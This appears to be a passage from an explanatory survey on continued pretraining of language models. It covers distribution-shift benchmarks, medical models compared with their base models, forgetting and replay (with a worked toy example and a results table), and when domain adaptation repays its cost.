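PovertyMap involves estimating wealth from satellite images, and CivilComments involves detecting toxic comments about different groups of people. Only Camelyon17 showed a large gain, and its standard deviation between runs also fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. On FMoW, the gain of 1.5 points was no larger than the standard deviation for ordinary training.

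The connectivity account may explain the success on Camelyon17. The random color changes used in creating views are similar to the differences in staining between hospitals, so they should connect slides of the same tissue type across hospitals. The iWildCam result is discouraging for the ecologists, but its unlabeled photographs came from cameras other than the test cameras. Photographs from the sites where the ecologists will use the classifier might help more.

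On the two text datasets, even true labels for the extra data added only 2.8 and 2.2 points, so unlabeled text had little room to help. Sagawa and colleagues note that BERT's pretraining text may already resemble comments and reviews. These tests measure accuracy for particular groups of people rather than on a new kind of writing, so they are closer to the shifts in proportion that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found pretraining does little to correct.

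### Medical models against their base models

Developers often train a new general model further on biomedical text and release the result as a medical version. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the exact models they came from, using multiple-choice questions from sources such as medical licensing exams.

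The best prompt wording for one language model may not suit another, so Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and solved examples on validation questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences were larger than chance would explain. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

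The results depended heavily on the method of comparison. With no solved examples in the prompt, medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. That share rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any advantage in accuracy, however small, as a win. Published claims for specialized models can therefore reflect the choice of prompt more than the extra training.

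One likely reason the benefit was small is that most of the medical models trained on PubMed articles, which are often also in the open datasets used to pretrain general models. Among the medical models, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without solved examples, and its accuracy was fairly low.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added fine-tuning and questions about real clinical notes. After fine-tuning, the medical models were on average 1.6 points more accurate than their base models on questions of medical knowledge, but they showed no significant overall gain on clinical notes. When prompted with three examples, they did significantly worse than their base models in 56.7% of the comparisons on notes. Clinical notes contain jargon and grammatical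 errors that are rare in journal articles, so further pretraining on articles may not help with notes, even though both are medical text.

These results concern particular released models, some of which were trained on conversations and exam questions as well as articles. They don't rule out gains from further pretraining in other fields or on better data. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) cites SaulLM-7B, which outperformed its base model on legal benchmarks after training on 30 billion tokens of legal text with measures to limit forgetting.

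Whether further pretraining appears to help also depends on the measure used. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medicine and tested 18 checkpoints of each. Judges began to prefer the adapted models' answers early on, largely because the answers sounded more medical. Factual knowledge improved later, and sometimes kept improving after the preference scores leveled off.

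### Forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining can also erase abilities that the model had before, because the new text gives it no reason to keep them. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining data into the new data. If r is the share of replay, training minimizes

(1 − r) × loss on target text + r × loss on general text.

A little replay can lower the loss on general text while barely raising the loss on target text, as an invented example with a single weight w shows. Suppose the general loss is (w − 1)² and the target loss is (w − 3)². If a fraction r of the training mixture is replayed general text, training leads to w = 3 − 2r. Without replay, w is 3, the target loss is 0 and the general loss is 4. With 5% replay, w is 2.9, which lowers the general loss to 3.61 and raises the target loss to only 0.01. Going from 25% to 50% replay lowers the general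 loss by 1.25 but raises the target loss by 0.75.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the trade-off by training models on English, then French, then German. The table gives the final loss on each language (lower is better).

| Model | Replay | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million weights | None | 4.70 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
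| 99 million | 25% | 4.03 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| 99 million | 50% | 3.60 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| 560 million | None | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 560 million | 25% | 3.53 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 560 million | 50% | 3.12 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | None | 3.70 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 25% | 2.78 | 1.87 | 2.22 |

Replay always helped to preserve English. With 25% replay, the 560-million-weight model ended with a lower English loss than the billion-weight model without replay. Replay's effect on German, the newest language, was less consistent. In the two smaller models, 25% replay lowered the German loss, but in the larger of those two, much of that improvement disappeared at 50%. In the largest model, even 25% replay raised the German loss.

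The best share of replayed general text varies between studies. *EvoLM* (2025) recommends about 5%. In its runs of 50 billion tokens, 1.6 billion tokens of replay were too few and 16 billion too many. With enough domain text, later fine-tuning on tasks from that domain also improved OOD performance. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that, for code and mathematics, mixing specialized text with general text worked better than using specialized text alone. After fine-tuning, the models trained on mixtures did better on both the specialized task and general text, though the models tested had at most 160 million weights.

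The learning rate matters too. Pretraining normally ends at a low rate, which makes a model slow to adapt to new text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that raising the rate again and then lowering it improved adaptation but increased forgetting, so it combined this schedule with replay. Raising the rate more gradually made no apparent difference.

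Replay requires the original data, which many developers don't publish. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model itself can be an effective substitute. Ordinary continued pretraining is also known to weaken a trained model's ability to follow instructions, as Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow*. They propose writing the self-supervised exercises as instructions and responses.

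### When the extra stage is worth its cost

The extra stage helps most when the target data differ from what the model has already learned. Gururangan and colleagues found that biomedical and computer science papers shared less vocabulary with RoBERTa's pretraining text than news and reviews did. DAPT produced an average gain of 4.7 points in biomedicine and computer science, but only 0.9 in news and reviews. After DAPT on news, RoBERTa's loss on held-out news articles was slightly higher than before (1.16 against 1.08), which suggests it had little left to learn from them. Comparing loss before and after DAPT requires no labels, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on the task.

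The amount of target data matters less than how closely the data match the task. In experiments by Gururangan and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on 500 labeled sentences from abstracts scored 79.3 without further pretraining and 82.5 after DAPT on 47 GB of biomedical papers. Pretraining instead on 27 MB of unlabeled sentences from the same collection as the task data gave 83.4. For tasks without such a collection, they tested searching the biomedical papers for sentences similar to those in the task, and 24 MB of these gave 81.7. TAPT on the 500 sentences alone was nearly 60 times faster than DAPT but scored only half a point higher than no further pretraining.

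More text from a field brings diminishing gains. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) trained Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on 400 million tokens of company filings. Most of the reduction in loss on the filings came in the first 200 million tokens, and loss on general text barely changed. *FinBERT2* (2025) measured accuracy on financial tasks instead. Its average score rose from 91.0 to 91.9 with 7.3 billion tokens of financial text, and to 93.0 with 32 billion.

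A base model that already handles the target domain well has less to gain from further pretraining. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) adapted nine language models to Québec French, using 30 million tokens in each experiment, and found that the benefit depended strongly on how well the model already handled the dialect. It therefore makes sense to test the base model first on a small labeled sample from the target domain, using prompts chosen for that model. If it already does well, the money is probably better spent on labels or on a better general model.

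If the base model does poorly and there is plenty of closely matched unlabeled data, a short run of further pretraining with some replay is a reasonable next step. The adapted model should then be compared with both its base and a larger general model. Doll and colleagues found that their larger adapted models closed more of the gap to the next size up, but the improvement in preference scores per unit of computation fell about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest.
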